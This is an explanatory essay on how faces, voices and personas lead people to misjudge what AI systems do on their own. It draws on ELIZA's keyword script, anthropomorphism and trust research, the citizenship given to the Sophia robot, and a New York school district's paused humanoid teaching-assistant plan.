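# Apparent and actual agency in AI systems: how faces, voices and personas mislead people about what a machine does on its own

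## What apparent and actual agency are, and how they come apart

A machine's apparent agency is how much people think it acts on its own. Its actual agency is how much it picks goals and steps, carries them out and keeps going without a person deciding for it. Most people can't inspect how a machine works, so they judge its agency from cues such as a face, a voice, a name, the word "I" on a screen or the maker's description. These cues can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a machine's agency. A humanoid robot that folds laundry on a stage may have a person with a headset steering its arms from the next room, while a plain text box with no name or face may belong to a program that sends email and deletes files all night.

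The problem is older than current AI. In 1966, users of ELIZA, a simple program that held typed conversations, credited it with understanding it did not have. Such mistakes matter more now because of chatbots and AI agents. Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce their own, and companies often give them a persona, a character with a name and a manner. AI agents use the same models to take actions, such as buying things or changing files. Someone who misjudges what such a system does on its own will watch it too little or too much, and may blame the wrong party when something goes wrong.

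### Four questions about any system

Actual agency comes in degrees and has several parts, so a single label such as "autonomous" hides a good deal. Four questions bring the parts out: who sets the goal, who chooses the steps, what the system can do without approval, and how long it continues alone. Some typical answers:

| System | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the steps | What it does without approval | How long it continues alone |
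|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The householder | Nobody; it follows a fixed rule | Switches the heating on and off | Years |
| Chess program | Its programmers | The program | Makes moves on the board | One game |
| Email assistant that drafts | The user | The program | Writes text that only the user sees | One draft |
| Email assistant that sends | The user | The program | Writes to other people in the user's name | Hours or days |
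| Robot under remote control | The operator | The operator | Keeps its balance, perhaps | Seconds |

A system can rank high on one of these questions and low on another. A thermostat runs for years without choosing anything, and a chess program chooses its moves freely but can act only on a chessboard. The two email assistants could run on the same language model and write identical sentences, so a user who saw only the text could not tell them apart.

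People set the goal in every row, though some specify it more fully than others. A user who types "sort out my inbox" leaves the program to work out what counts as sorted. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system like this, which pursues goals with some operational autonomy but takes its objectives and limits from human design and use. They distinguish this operational agency from stronger forms that involve intention or moral responsibility.

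Agency is separate from competence. A chess program can beat every human player and still have very little agency, while a clumsy AI agent left unsupervised for a weekend with a company credit card has a lot. Agency is also separate from consciousness, so the entries in the table don't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 3.39% thought, firmly or tentatively, that the AI systems of the day were conscious, and 82.42% thought they were not. They also cite AI researchers whose median estimate was a 1% chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 70% chance that they would exist by 2100.

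### Why people see agency so readily

Movement alone can make something appear to be an agent. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 undergraduate women to watch it and write down what happened. One student described it almost entirely as geometry, though even she eventually called the large triangle "he". All the others saw living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and nineteen told a connected story, often about two men and a girl. Another 36 students answered questions about what kind of person each shape was, and 35 of them described the large triangle in words such as aggressive, mean or bullying. The first group is the better evidence because the questions given to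 the second assumed that the shapes were people. But even in the first group, a student who wrote that a triangle was in a rage did not necessarily believe it. Heider and Simmel themselves used words like "fight" and "chase" to summarize the film, because a purely geometrical account would have been too hard to follow.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this way of talking. To adopt what he called the intentional stance is to predict what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. In his example, which Freire and colleagues retell, someone playing against a chess program does better to suppose that it "wants" to protect its queen than to work through the physics of the computer. Using the stance doesn't commit anyone to a view of what the program is, so it isn't a mistake in itself to talk about what a machine wants. But a user makes a mistake if she concludes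 that an assistant that "wants to help" will stop and ask before it does something she would regret. Whether it stops depends on its permissions and its design, and she can't learn about either from the stance.

Explanations for why the habit is so strong are partly guesswork. Justin Barrett, who studies the cognitive origins of religion, argues that people over-detect agents because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator wasted only a little of their ancestors' effort, while failing to recognize a real predator could be fatal. That would explain a general bias, but not why the same person pleads with a printer one day and treats it as a machine the next.

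Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, offer an account of the variation. On their theory, anthropomorphism (the attribution of human traits or mental states to things that are not human) depends on three factors:

- **Elicited agent knowledge:** how readily a person's knowledge of human beings comes to mind and seems to fit the thing in question.
- **Effectance motivation:** how much the person wants to explain and predict its behaviour.
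- **Sociality motivation:** how much the person lacks, and wants, human company.

A chatbot can engage all of them at once, even without a face. It produces fluent language, which until recently only people did, few users can explain its output in mechanical terms, and it is available at any hour. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. They warn that people may do this even when they know they are talking to a computer.

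Researchers dispute how automatic such reactions are. In 1994 Clifford Nass and colleagues had Stanford students take a short lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then displayed praise for its own teaching. Ten students rated the session on the same machine and ten on an identical machine in another room. The first group gave higher ratings, averaging 5.6 against 4.5, much as people go easier on a teacher who asks them face to face. The computer had no voice or picture, and its text never used "I". Nass's group concluded that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, whatever their experience, a theory called Computers Are Social Actors (CASA).

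Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference, with an average of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar proposes that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off, but acknowledges that people today may also be polite to both computers because they assume the two share data. The original estimate was also imprecise because it came from groups of ten. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that chatbots are still new enough for CASA to hold, but this is a prediction. *One size fits all?* reports that participants did not show robots the same consideration that people show one another, even after the researchers adapted the task. The social treatment of machines therefore looks less like a fixed reflex than Nass's group supposed, and results from one kind of machine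 may not apply to another.

It also matters which capacities people attribute to a machine, because they judge minds on more than one dimension. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters, among them a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey dealt with one mental capacity or one personal judgment, such as which of two characters was more able to feel pain. The capacity ratings fell along two dimensions, Experience (hunger, fear, pain, joy and the like) and Agency (self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought). Respondents gave God a great deal of Agency and little Experience. They rated Kismet almost at zero on Experience, according to an Econlib commentator's reading of the paper's chart, so a robot built for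 company does not necessarily persuade people that it feels anything.

People thought characters with higher Agency scores deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for Experience), and they were more reluctant to harm characters with higher Experience scores (0.85, against 0.26 for Agency). The Agency score measures perceived agency, and it includes capacities such as memory that a machine may have without doing anything on its own. Still, the correlation suggests that people who misjudge a machine's agency may also misjudge who should answer for what it did.

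### Over-attribution, under-attribution and trust

Over-attribution is crediting a system with more agency than it has, and under-attribution is crediting it with less. An audience over-attributes agency when it thinks a remotely controlled robot is acting alone, and so overlooks the operator. A manager under-attributes agency when an AI agent sends messages without approval and the manager assumes that an employee approved each one. The manager then looks for a human decision that doesn't exist.

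Both errors concern what the machine does, which is easy to confuse with how it looks. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) distinguish how humanlike a designer makes a robot from how many human qualities people attribute to it. The two can match, as when a robot's face leads people to think it has a mind. They can also differ, since people attribute intentions to machines that nobody designed to seem human and attribute few human qualities to some that were. The distinction is useful for designers, but a match does not make the attribution true. A robot's face can work as intended and convince everyone that the robot is thinking for itself while an operator steers it.

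Whether such a mistake does damage depends largely on what people then rely on the machine to do. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. When trust exceeds capability, people misuse automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People who trust automation too little leave good equipment unused, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

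Lee and See add a finer measure, functional specificity, which is how closely people match their trust to each function of a system rather than to the system as a whole. An assistant may deserve trust for writing drafts but much less for sending finished mail.

Over-attribution of agency need not go with too much trust, nor under-attribution with too little. A person may believe that a robot has a will of its own and keep well away from it. Someone who believes that a program can do nothing without her has no reason to watch it.

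### When checking pays: a worked example

Checking an action pays when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of the check:

*p × C > k*

*p* is the chance of an error, *C* is the harm an error does and *k* is the burden of checking. The rule applies as written when a check catches every error. If it catches only a share *d*, the left side becomes *d × p × C*.

Suppose a user's time is worth $30 an hour and she takes a minute to inspect each message as soon as the assistant finishes it, so *k* is $0.50. One message in 50 contains a serious mistake, so *p* is 0.02. If the assistant only drafts, she will find the mistake anyway when she reads the draft before sending it, and the delay costs her, say, $5. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5, or $0.10 a message, so the extra check isn't worth it. If the assistant sends the message itself, a wrong price reaches a client and costs $200.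 The expected loss is then 0.02 × $200, or $4 a message, so she should check every time.

Three mistaken beliefs lead her to the wrong choice:

| What she believes | What is true | Loss she expects without a check | What she does | What it costs her per message | What the right choice would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It drafts; 1 error in 50 | It sends; 1 error in 50 | $0.10 | Skips the check | $4.00 | $0.50 |
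| It sends; 1 error in 1,000 | It sends; 1 error in 50 | $0.20 | Skips the check | $4.00 | $0.50 |
| It sends; 1 error in 50 | It drafts; 1 error in 50 | $4.00 | Checks | $0.50 | $0.10 |

In the first row, she attributes too little agency to the assistant. Across a hundred messages, she expects to lose $10 but loses $400 on average, when checking them all would have cost $50. She is wrong about what the assistant does without approval. Her opinion of its reliability is exactly right, so better information about error rates would not help her.

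The second row is a case of plain overtrust, in which she knows that the assistant sends but thinks it is more accurate than it is. Underestimating the error rate does harm only if her estimate falls below the break-even point, which for a sending assistant is $0.50 ÷ $200, or one error in 400. If she had guessed one in 100, half the true rate, she would still have checked.

With these figures, over-attribution, in the third row, wastes $0.40 a message, far less than the $3.50 she loses by under-attributing. But a user who tires of the constant checking may give up on a useful tool.

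Experience will correct the three beliefs at different speeds. A user who checks every message soon notices that the messages are still in the drafts folder. If messages are sent without her review, at 20 a working day, about two bad ones reach clients each week, and she learns of them only if a client complains.

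## ELIZA, 1966: a simple program that users credited with understanding

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. It ran on a mainframe, and people conversed with it through electric typewriters that printed the exchange on paper. In its best-known role, it imitated a psychotherapist.

ELIZA had about as much actual agency as a thermostat. People had written every rule it followed, it could do little except type a line of text, and after each line it stopped until the user typed again. Users overestimated its understanding more than its independence.

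### One sentence through the program

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) includes the full therapist script, called DOCTOR, so a reader can work out the program's replies by hand. The script is a list of keywords, most of them with rules for turning a sentence into a reply. The paper's sample conversation includes the sentence "My mother takes care of me."

The program scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word. It swaps pronouns, so "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you", and the text becomes "your mother takes care of you". It also records each keyword and its rank. Here the only keyword with reply rules is "my", which has rank 2.

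When a sentence has several keywords, the highest-ranked one determines the reply. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" has rank 2 and "I" has rank 0, because Weizenbaum thought people who say "everybody" usually have someone in particular in mind. "Computer" has rank 50, the highest in the script, so almost any sentence that mentions one gets a reply such as "DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU".

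Next the program tries to split the sentence with a decomposition rule, which is a pattern of fixed words and gaps. The first rule for "my" looks for "your" and, somewhere after it, a word that the script tags as a family member. The rule fits and gives five parts:

| Part | What the rule looks for | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any words, or none | Nothing |
| 2 | "your" | your |
| 3 | Any words, or none | Nothing |
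| 4 | A family word | mother |
| 5 | Any words, or none | takes care of you |

Each decomposition rule has its own reassembly templates, and the program uses them in turn. This rule has four, and the program had already used the first, "TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY", to answer the user's previous sentence, about getting along with her mother. The second is "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY" followed by part 5, so the program types "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU".

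That is a sensible question, but if she had typed "My mother died on Tuesday" at the same point, the same rule and template would have produced "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY DIED ON TUESDAY".

If the program finds no keyword, it usually types a stock remark such as "PLEASE GO ON", but sometimes it types one it saved earlier. It saves a remark whenever "my" is the top keyword, by rewording a copy of the user's sentence. At the end of the sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", which isn't in the script. The program then types a saved question about whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there, which she had mentioned near the start.

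The program mentioned the boyfriend because that remark was the oldest in its store, although it looks as though a therapist has connected him with the bullies. Any other unrecognized word would have brought out the same remark. Weizenbaum says in his paper only that the use of a stored remark depends on "a certain counting mechanism". Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, explains from the program's source code that a counter runs repeatedly from 1 to 4, and the program uses a stored remark only when the counter is at 4.

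### Why the script was a therapist's

DOCTOR imitates a therapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this setting because such a therapist can pose as someone who knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist knows what boats are and has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum described the knowledge and purpose that she credits to the other speaker as her own contribution to the conversation.

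In a second paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) reported that he also told newcomers to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to leave that role. When they did leave it, the replies quickly got worse. For example, when someone typed "your foot itches", which few patients would say to a therapist, the restored program answered "WHY ARE YOU CONCERNED OVER MY FOOT ITCHES".

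Weizenbaum added that the smoothness some readers found in the sample conversation came from their own interpretation. Apart from the final remark about the boyfriend, each of ELIZA's replies is based only on the sentence just before it.

He regarded this concealment as a defect. For a later version of ELIZA he wrote a script about geometry that exposed the program's misunderstandings. When a user gave the radius of a ball and asked for its area, the program asked whether it should treat the ball as a circle. The user typed "no", and it proposed a sphere. The user could see and correct the program's misunderstanding, which DOCTOR's users could not do.

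### A platform for many scripts

Weizenbaum published the script but not the program that ran it, and for about fifty years hardly anyone saw the original. Most people who tried ELIZA were using a copy. A version in the programming language Lisp spread among researchers over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and a BASIC version by Jeff Shrager appeared in a hobbyist magazine in 1977. In 2021, Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley looked for the original and found a printout of the code among Weizenbaum's papers.

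Lane, Hay and colleagues got ELIZA running again on a simulated IBM 7094, the model of computer Weizenbaum had used (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). They had to write several missing functions and track down a one-character error, but 96% of the running code matches the printout exactly. In December 2024 the restored program reproduced the published conversation in all but two places, where the script relied on a feature that this early version lacked. It also crashed whenever a user typed a number.

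The code includes a "teaching" mode that Weizenbaum's paper barely mentions. A user who types a plus sign gets the reply "PLEASE INSTRUCT ME" and can then add or change rules during a conversation. This explains why the program is named after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller who learns to speak like a lady in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion*.

DOCTOR was only one of several scripts for ELIZA. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), introducing their book *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), list others for teaching mathematics, for psychiatric research, for discussing a poet's work about the Belsen concentration camp and for parodying Richard Nixon. They count at least five versions of the program. The later ones could run several scripts at once, and teachers used them at MIT and Harvard.

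Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for research into how people interpret, and misinterpret, a computer's output, and never meant to build a chatbot. The 1966 paper does propose such research, including making the program steadily worse to see at what point users stopped believing in it. Shrager also cites an unpublished outline, signed by Weizenbaum, that opens with the topic of "understanding and misunderstanding".

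The other scripts survive and are very good evidence that ELIZA was a general system. Weizenbaum's intentions are harder to establish. He never carried out the experiments, and his 1966 paper describes the therapist scripts as the only serious ones so far. Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed him for a history of AI, wrote that he intended ELIZA to simulate or caricature a therapist. He may well have wanted both a research tool and a good demonstration, and the demonstration became famous.

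### The secretary and the other users

The best-known story about ELIZA concerns Weizenbaum's secretary. In his 1967 telling, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought this showed how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding.

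Her request doesn't show that she believed ELIZA understood her. Someone typing about her private life may not want her employer to read it, whatever she thinks of the machine, and the typewriter left a printed record. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum's ideas, quotes a suggestion by the scholar Nick Montfort that such a session may have felt like keeping one.

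Later writers often assume that the secretary was also the "young lady" in the sample conversation. In March 2024, Berry and Ciston (2024) asked whether either woman had existed, or whether Weizenbaum had combined several users into one. That August they added that they believed they knew the secretary's name "with a high degree of certainty" and were debating how to acknowledge her. So she was probably a real person, but her employer's eyewitness account is still the only evidence of what she did.

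The sample conversation is weaker evidence. Berry and Ciston compared its versions and found that the text kept changing until 1966. In a printout from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, and her mother doesn't appear. Shrager's 2021 account concludes that Weizenbaum almost certainly constructed the conversation for the paper, or at least heavily cleaned up a real one. The conversation shows what the program could do, but not how an ordinary user behaved.

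Better records survive in the archive of Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who studied how people make sense of everyday encounters. They are printouts of real people's conversations with ELIZA, from an experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital in which psychiatric researchers used a modified script called YapYap. Shrager reports that running the script today reproduces those conversations exactly, so nobody seems to have edited them.

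The hospital researchers wrote that the program's plausible replies often led to disputes about how intelligent the computer was, which suggests that not all users and onlookers were fooled. Professionals disagreed too. Weizenbaum recalled psychiatrists who became "instant converts" and urged him to develop ELIZA for treatment, while his contacts at the hospital were much more cautious. Jeff Barnett, who worked with a copy of the program in California, remembered two psychology professors who laughed and called it perfect for showing students how not to do this kind of therapy.

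Weizenbaum also wrote in the 1966 paper that some subjects "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. These people apparently thought a person was typing the replies, which is a different mistake from any in the secretary's story. He didn't say how many there were, how many others had tried the program, or what he had told them beforehand.

It is therefore reasonable to believe that some users took ELIZA for a person and that others confided in it while knowing it was a program. Neither of Weizenbaum's papers has enough evidence to estimate what share of users did either, or even to say that most did. His instructions also make users' behavior harder to interpret, because a user who addressed the program as a doctor may only have been following them.

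### Weizenbaum's measure of success, and his change of mind

Four years before the ELIZA paper, Weizenbaum had proposed a way to measure this sort of thing. His 1962 article "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent" described a simple method for playing gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. Anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program, he argued, is setting out to fool some observers for some time. The programmer's success is then

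*success = share of observers fooled × length of time they stay fooled*

Weizenbaum's formula multiplies the share of observers a program fools by how long it fools them. A program that fools half its observers for ten minutes scores five minutes, and so does one that fools a tenth of them for fifty. He was being sarcastic about AI research, and added that programs so complicated that their own authors lose track of them "obviously have the highest IQ's". The formula is still useful because it separates how many people are fooled from how long it lasts. His two papers on ELIZA give neither number.

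The formula assumes that observers stop being fooled once they understand how the program works. The 1966 paper opens with the same idea: once someone explains a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". The secretary is an exception, because she wanted to be alone with the program even though she knew it wasn't a person. If being fooled means taking the program for a person, she adds nothing to the score.

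In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled with alarm how quickly people had become emotionally involved with DOCTOR. He wrote that very short exposures to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He also worried that computers were encouraging people to see themselves as machines and to confuse judgment with calculation.

Weizenbaum's main conclusion was that there are things computers ought not to do, even if they can. He accepted that a computer might make judicial or psychiatric decisions, and that some might even be correct. But he thought that it would always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", so people should not give it the job. In 1972 he had raised a related problem. If nobody is responsible for a machine's output, people harmed by it have no way to challenge it.

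"Delusional" is a strong word for the evidence Weizenbaum had. Shrager argues that users were doing nothing abnormal, because people constantly fill in meaning that a speaker hasn't supplied, and they get it wrong fairly often. Weizenbaum once compared the effect to a cocktail party, where people give suitable answers to remarks they haven't fully understood. His objection to computer judges would still apply if nobody ever mistook the machine for a person, because it concerns the grounds of the decision.

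The name "ELIZA effect" probably came later than the program. IEEE Spectrum credits it to Weizenbaum, but Berry and Ciston say others coined it afterwards, and neither source identifies its first use. Writers often quote a 1995 definition by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who described people's susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols, especially words, that computers put together. Under this definition, a user can know she is dealing with a computer and still be subject to the effect.

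### Why knowing it was a machine did not end the response

IEEE Spectrum reports, without giving a source, that users still felt close to ELIZA after Weizenbaum explained how it worked. The secretary's case is better documented, but it shows only that she knew ELIZA was a program. She may never have seen the keywords and templates it used.

Even a user who had read the script would struggle to use that knowledge during a conversation. To predict the next line, she would have to remember the rank of every keyword, which template came next and the counter's current value. She would find it far easier to take Dennett's intentional stance, treat the reply as an answer and respond to it.

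Weizenbaum's explanation was that people protect their first impression of whoever they are talking to. If a reply is odd, they find a reason for it, and the reason may even raise their opinion of the speaker. But when the excuses become too large or start to contradict one another, he wrote, "the entire image may crumble". He thought this was true of conversations with people as well as machines.

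According to Freire and colleagues, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that the impression of a real speaker disappears quickly with ELIZA, but that nothing in a conversation with a current language model upsets it. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the impression is correct for language models. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis", which holds that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans.

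They seem to be right about ELIZA. Weizenbaum himself said that its replies got worse as soon as users left their role. The secretary had typed only a few sentences when she asked him to leave, so her impression of the program could still have faded within the hour.

Freire and colleagues raise two objections about language models. The first is that the models' accuracy can decline over a long conversation. This objection is fairly weak, since a person who loses track of a conversation after an hour still seems like a person, and ELIZA could fail on a single sentence about a foot. The second, more serious objection is that even a system's consistency doesn't prove that users are right about what lies behind its words, and better performance might only strengthen the ELIZA effect.

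Weizenbaum's formula can't settle the disagreement, because it counts only the time during which people are fooled. A user who spends a year treating a chatbot as a real speaker adds nothing to the score if Cappelen and Dever are right, and the whole year if they are wrong. Anyone can check whether ELIZA's users were fooled by reading its script, which gives the word "mother" a tag and four templates, but language models have no such script.

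## Sophia and Sally: robots given a face and a life story

On October 25, 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to a robot named Sophia. The robot had a woman's face and a transparent skull that showed its electronics. When the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin raised the dangers of AI on stage, it replied that he had been reading too much Elon Musk. Sophia had a face, a voice, a birthday and a public career, whereas ELIZA's users had seen only typed text, but some of Sophia's conversation came from similar software.

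Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company, made Sophia. David Hanson, who ran the company, is a sculptor who once worked at Disney and has a doctorate in engineering and interactive arts. The New Yorker reports that Hanson said Sophia's citizenship surprised him, and that people have proposed marriage to the robot.

### What Sophia consisted of

Motors under Sophia's synthetic skin produced its expressions, and cameras let it turn its eyes toward a face. Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, described three ways of controlling what it said:

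- **Script:** People wrote the words beforehand, and the robot recited them with matching expressions. The team used this for speeches, and sometimes for interviews when it had the questions in advance.
- **Chatbot:** In open conversation, a program chose among a large stock of prepared replies according to what the other person had said.
- **Research system:** OpenCog, software that Goertzel hoped would lead to human-level AI, ran mostly in the laboratory.

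The staff used either a script or the chatbot, depending on the occasion. With a script, Sophia didn't choose any of its words. As a chatbot, it chose its next line, as ELIZA did, but it had no aims of its own and did nothing once the conversation ended. The face looked the same in both modes, so viewers couldn't tell which one was running. The polished answers in Riyadh suggest that people had written most of them.

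Sophia's public appearances gave a different impression. In 2016 Hanson asked it on the television channel CNBC whether it wanted to destroy humans, and it said it would. It joked about dominating the human race on *The Tonight Show*, and two weeks before the Riyadh conference it exchanged remarks with the deputy secretary-general of the United Nations. A month after Riyadh, the UN's development agency named it an "innovation champion". Interviews, titles and citizenship normally go to people who have views and can be held to them, so even a viewer who ignored Sophia's silicone face could have concluded from the occasion that it spoke for itself.

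### Deception or theater?

In January 2018, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, attacked a Tech Insider interview with Sophia. He called the robot "Potemkin AI" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI", and accused the outlet of being complicit in a scam. A reply posted on Sophia's Twitter account described the robot as "a bit hurt". LeCun answered that Sophia was a puppet with no feelings or opinions, and that readers' comments showed many people were being deceived.

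The tweet about being hurt is better evidence for LeCun's case than the comments are. We can't tell from the comments what share of the audience was fooled, and some commenters may have been playing along. But whoever ran the account answered a charge of deception by saying the machine felt hurt, outside any performance and during a serious argument about what it was. LeCun's word "puppet" fits the scripted speeches but not the chatbot mode, in which nobody was choosing the lines as Sophia spoke.

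Hanson Robotics described Sophia as both a science-fiction character and a research platform. Goertzel told The Verge in November 2017 that it was not ideal for people to think the robot had human-level intelligence. But he said that explaining his logic software to the public achieved nothing, while a beautiful smiling face made people feel that such intelligence might be near. He preferred that people overestimate the prospects rather than dismiss them.

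The appeal to art is the best part of this defense. Nobody accuses a ventriloquist of fraud, and a character can make people think about a future that doesn't exist yet. But this argument works only if the audience knows it is watching a character, and a description on a company website does little to inform someone who sees on the news that a government has given the character citizenship. Sophia was also used in real research, such as when Goertzel, Hanson and colleagues tried the robot as a guide for meditation exercises, but that work didn't require it to appear at the UN. Goertzel's defense of the public engagement depends on the robot's face persuading people of something its software had not shown.

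Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher then at the University of Bath, objected to the citizenship. She told The Verge that it was about "having a supposed equal you can turn on and off", and asked how it affects people to think that they can buy a citizen. Her objection holds even if everyone in the hall knew how Sophia worked. In a 2017 paper with two legal scholars, Bryson had also warned that legal personhood for machines could shield the people behind them from liability. That danger was remote in Sophia's case, since Saudi officials didn't explain what rights or duties the citizenship carried, and the award seems to have been mainly publicity. Critics also noticed that Sophia had appeared without a male guardian or a headscarf, at a time when Saudi women needed a guardian's permission to travel abroad.

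### Humanwashing

Scorici, Schultz and Seele (2022), in *Anthropomorphization and beyond*, call this kind of presentation "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. By their definition, a company humanwashes a machine when it presents the machine as human-like in a way that misleads people about what it can do and what harm it might cause, whether or not the company intends to mislead them.

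This makes the charge easier to judge, because nobody has to prove what Hanson or Goertzel intended. It also makes the term very broad, since someone will misread almost any robot with a face. A critic should therefore at least show that the presentation caused the mistake. There is fairly good evidence that Sophia's presentation misled people about its capacities, since Goertzel himself said the smiling face made people feel that human-level AI was close. The claim that it misled people about harms is more speculative, but jokes about destroying humanity may have drawn attention to an imaginary danger and away from who was writing the robot's lines.

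Human likeness can also be the main thing a company sells. Realbotix, a robot maker that acquired the parent company of the sex-doll brand RealDoll in 2024, has been moving into education and health care, and sold a robot to a school in 2026. In *Rebranding Sex Robots*, Masterson and Robert examined 86 of the company's interviews and press releases and found that the material focused on the robots' social intelligence. Realbotix's chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, has said the company aims for robots and AI that are "indistinguishable from humans".

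### Sally

Salamanca is a small city in western New York that lies entirely within a Seneca Nation reservation. Its school district has about 1,300 students. In June 2026 the school board agreed to pay $57,590 for a Realbotix robot and a matching on-screen avatar, to be used first in high school AI and robotics courses, according to *Rural NY School District Will Be One of First to Bring Humanoid* (Manno, 2026). Students helped design the robot, called Sally, as a young woman with dark hair and an upbeat personality, according to *Sally the robot was coming to a New York school* (The Star, 2026).

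Sally was to have silicone skin and a mobile face. It would sit in a chair and move its arms and hands, but its legs would not work. Students would talk to it in class or use the avatar on their laptops, including after school. If a student gave an identification number, the robot could continue a conversation the student had begun with the avatar the day before. If a student mentioned suicide or another flagged subject, the system would automatically alert school administrators.

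Salamanca City Central School District played down how much Sally could do. Its *Preparing Students for Tomorrow While Keeping Learning at the Center* described Sally as "fundamentally different" from ChatGPT and other language models. Sally would draw only on material the district had loaded, and would answer "I don't know" to anything else. Yet Kiguel told Manno that the avatar could create lessons on whatever interested a student and translate into more than 100 languages. The superintendent, Mark Beehler, said Realbotix had trained the system to say it didn't know instead of making things up, which would be unnecessary if its answers were fixed in advance. Sally therefore probably ran on a tightly restricted language model, which would have let it vary its wording far more than Sophia's chatbot could.

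Manno's *I Interviewed Realbotix's AI Teaching Assistant. Here's What Happened* (2026) gives some idea of what the avatar did with that freedom. The avatar, which appears in a navy blazer and gold hoop earrings, told the reporter it would help teachers by monitoring students' progress and "supporting classroom organization". When she posed as a bullied student, it replied that "it makes sense that you would feel upset" and gave her sensible advice, arguing against revenge and telling her to talk to a trusted adult. In Kiguel's own demonstration, the avatar went further and said it was "really sorry", which attributes a feeling to the program, much as Sophia's tweet did.

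### Who objected, and to what

The district announced the plan on July 10. On July 24 the state education commissioner, Betty Rosa, wrote to Beehler that her department "remains concerned about the effect that a humanoid robot may have" in a classroom, according to *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny* (Manno, 2026). Hours later, while Realbotix was still building the robot, the district put the project on hold, saying it needed stronger agreements on student privacy.

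Rosa had also noticed that the district described Sally inconsistently. The district had assured her that the robot would not deliver instruction, but a presentation to the school board called it a "tutoring platform", according to Marcelo (2026) in *An Upstate New York school district bought a $60K robot teacher*.

The longest list of objections came from the state teachers' union, New York State United Teachers, in NYSUT's *Letter to Commissioner Betty A. Rosa* (2026). Few of the objections, from the union or anyone else, depended on how far Sally would act on its own:

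| Objection | Who raised it | Does it depend on what Sally would do on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that imitates a person doesn't belong in front of children | Rosa, NYSUT | No |
| Students might become attached to it | NYSUT | Hardly; people confided in ELIZA |
| The school might not keep students' conversations private | Rosa, NYSUT, parents | No |
| The maker has ties to a sex-doll company | NYSUT, residents | No |
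| The money should go to human staff | NYSUT, residents | Partly; it would have to do some of their work |
| It might give wrong or inappropriate answers, with nobody clearly accountable | NYSUT | Yes |
| It might fail to report that a student was in danger | NYSUT | Yes, but the fear is that it would do too little |

The last objection was to Sally's job title. Realbotix marketed the robot as a teacher's assistant, and in New York a teaching assistant is a certified person with training and a background check. The title suggested a colleague who would notice trouble and act on it, and the union, NYSUT, argued that Sally couldn't. It asked whether Sally would report what a human assistant must report, and what would happen if a struggling student never used one of the flagged words. It also pointed out that Sally can't move around, so it couldn't go after a student who ran away.

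Other complaints had little to do with the robot's lifelike appearance. One parent, Sierra Abrams, said AI would add to the community's environmental problems. Some Native American residents called the plan "culturally tone deaf", according to Free Press Journal's *Teachers Reject Humanoid Robot Classroom Trial*. Realbotix answered the sex-doll complaint by saying that Sally was a new, purpose-built machine and that the company's two businesses shared no staff or facilities.

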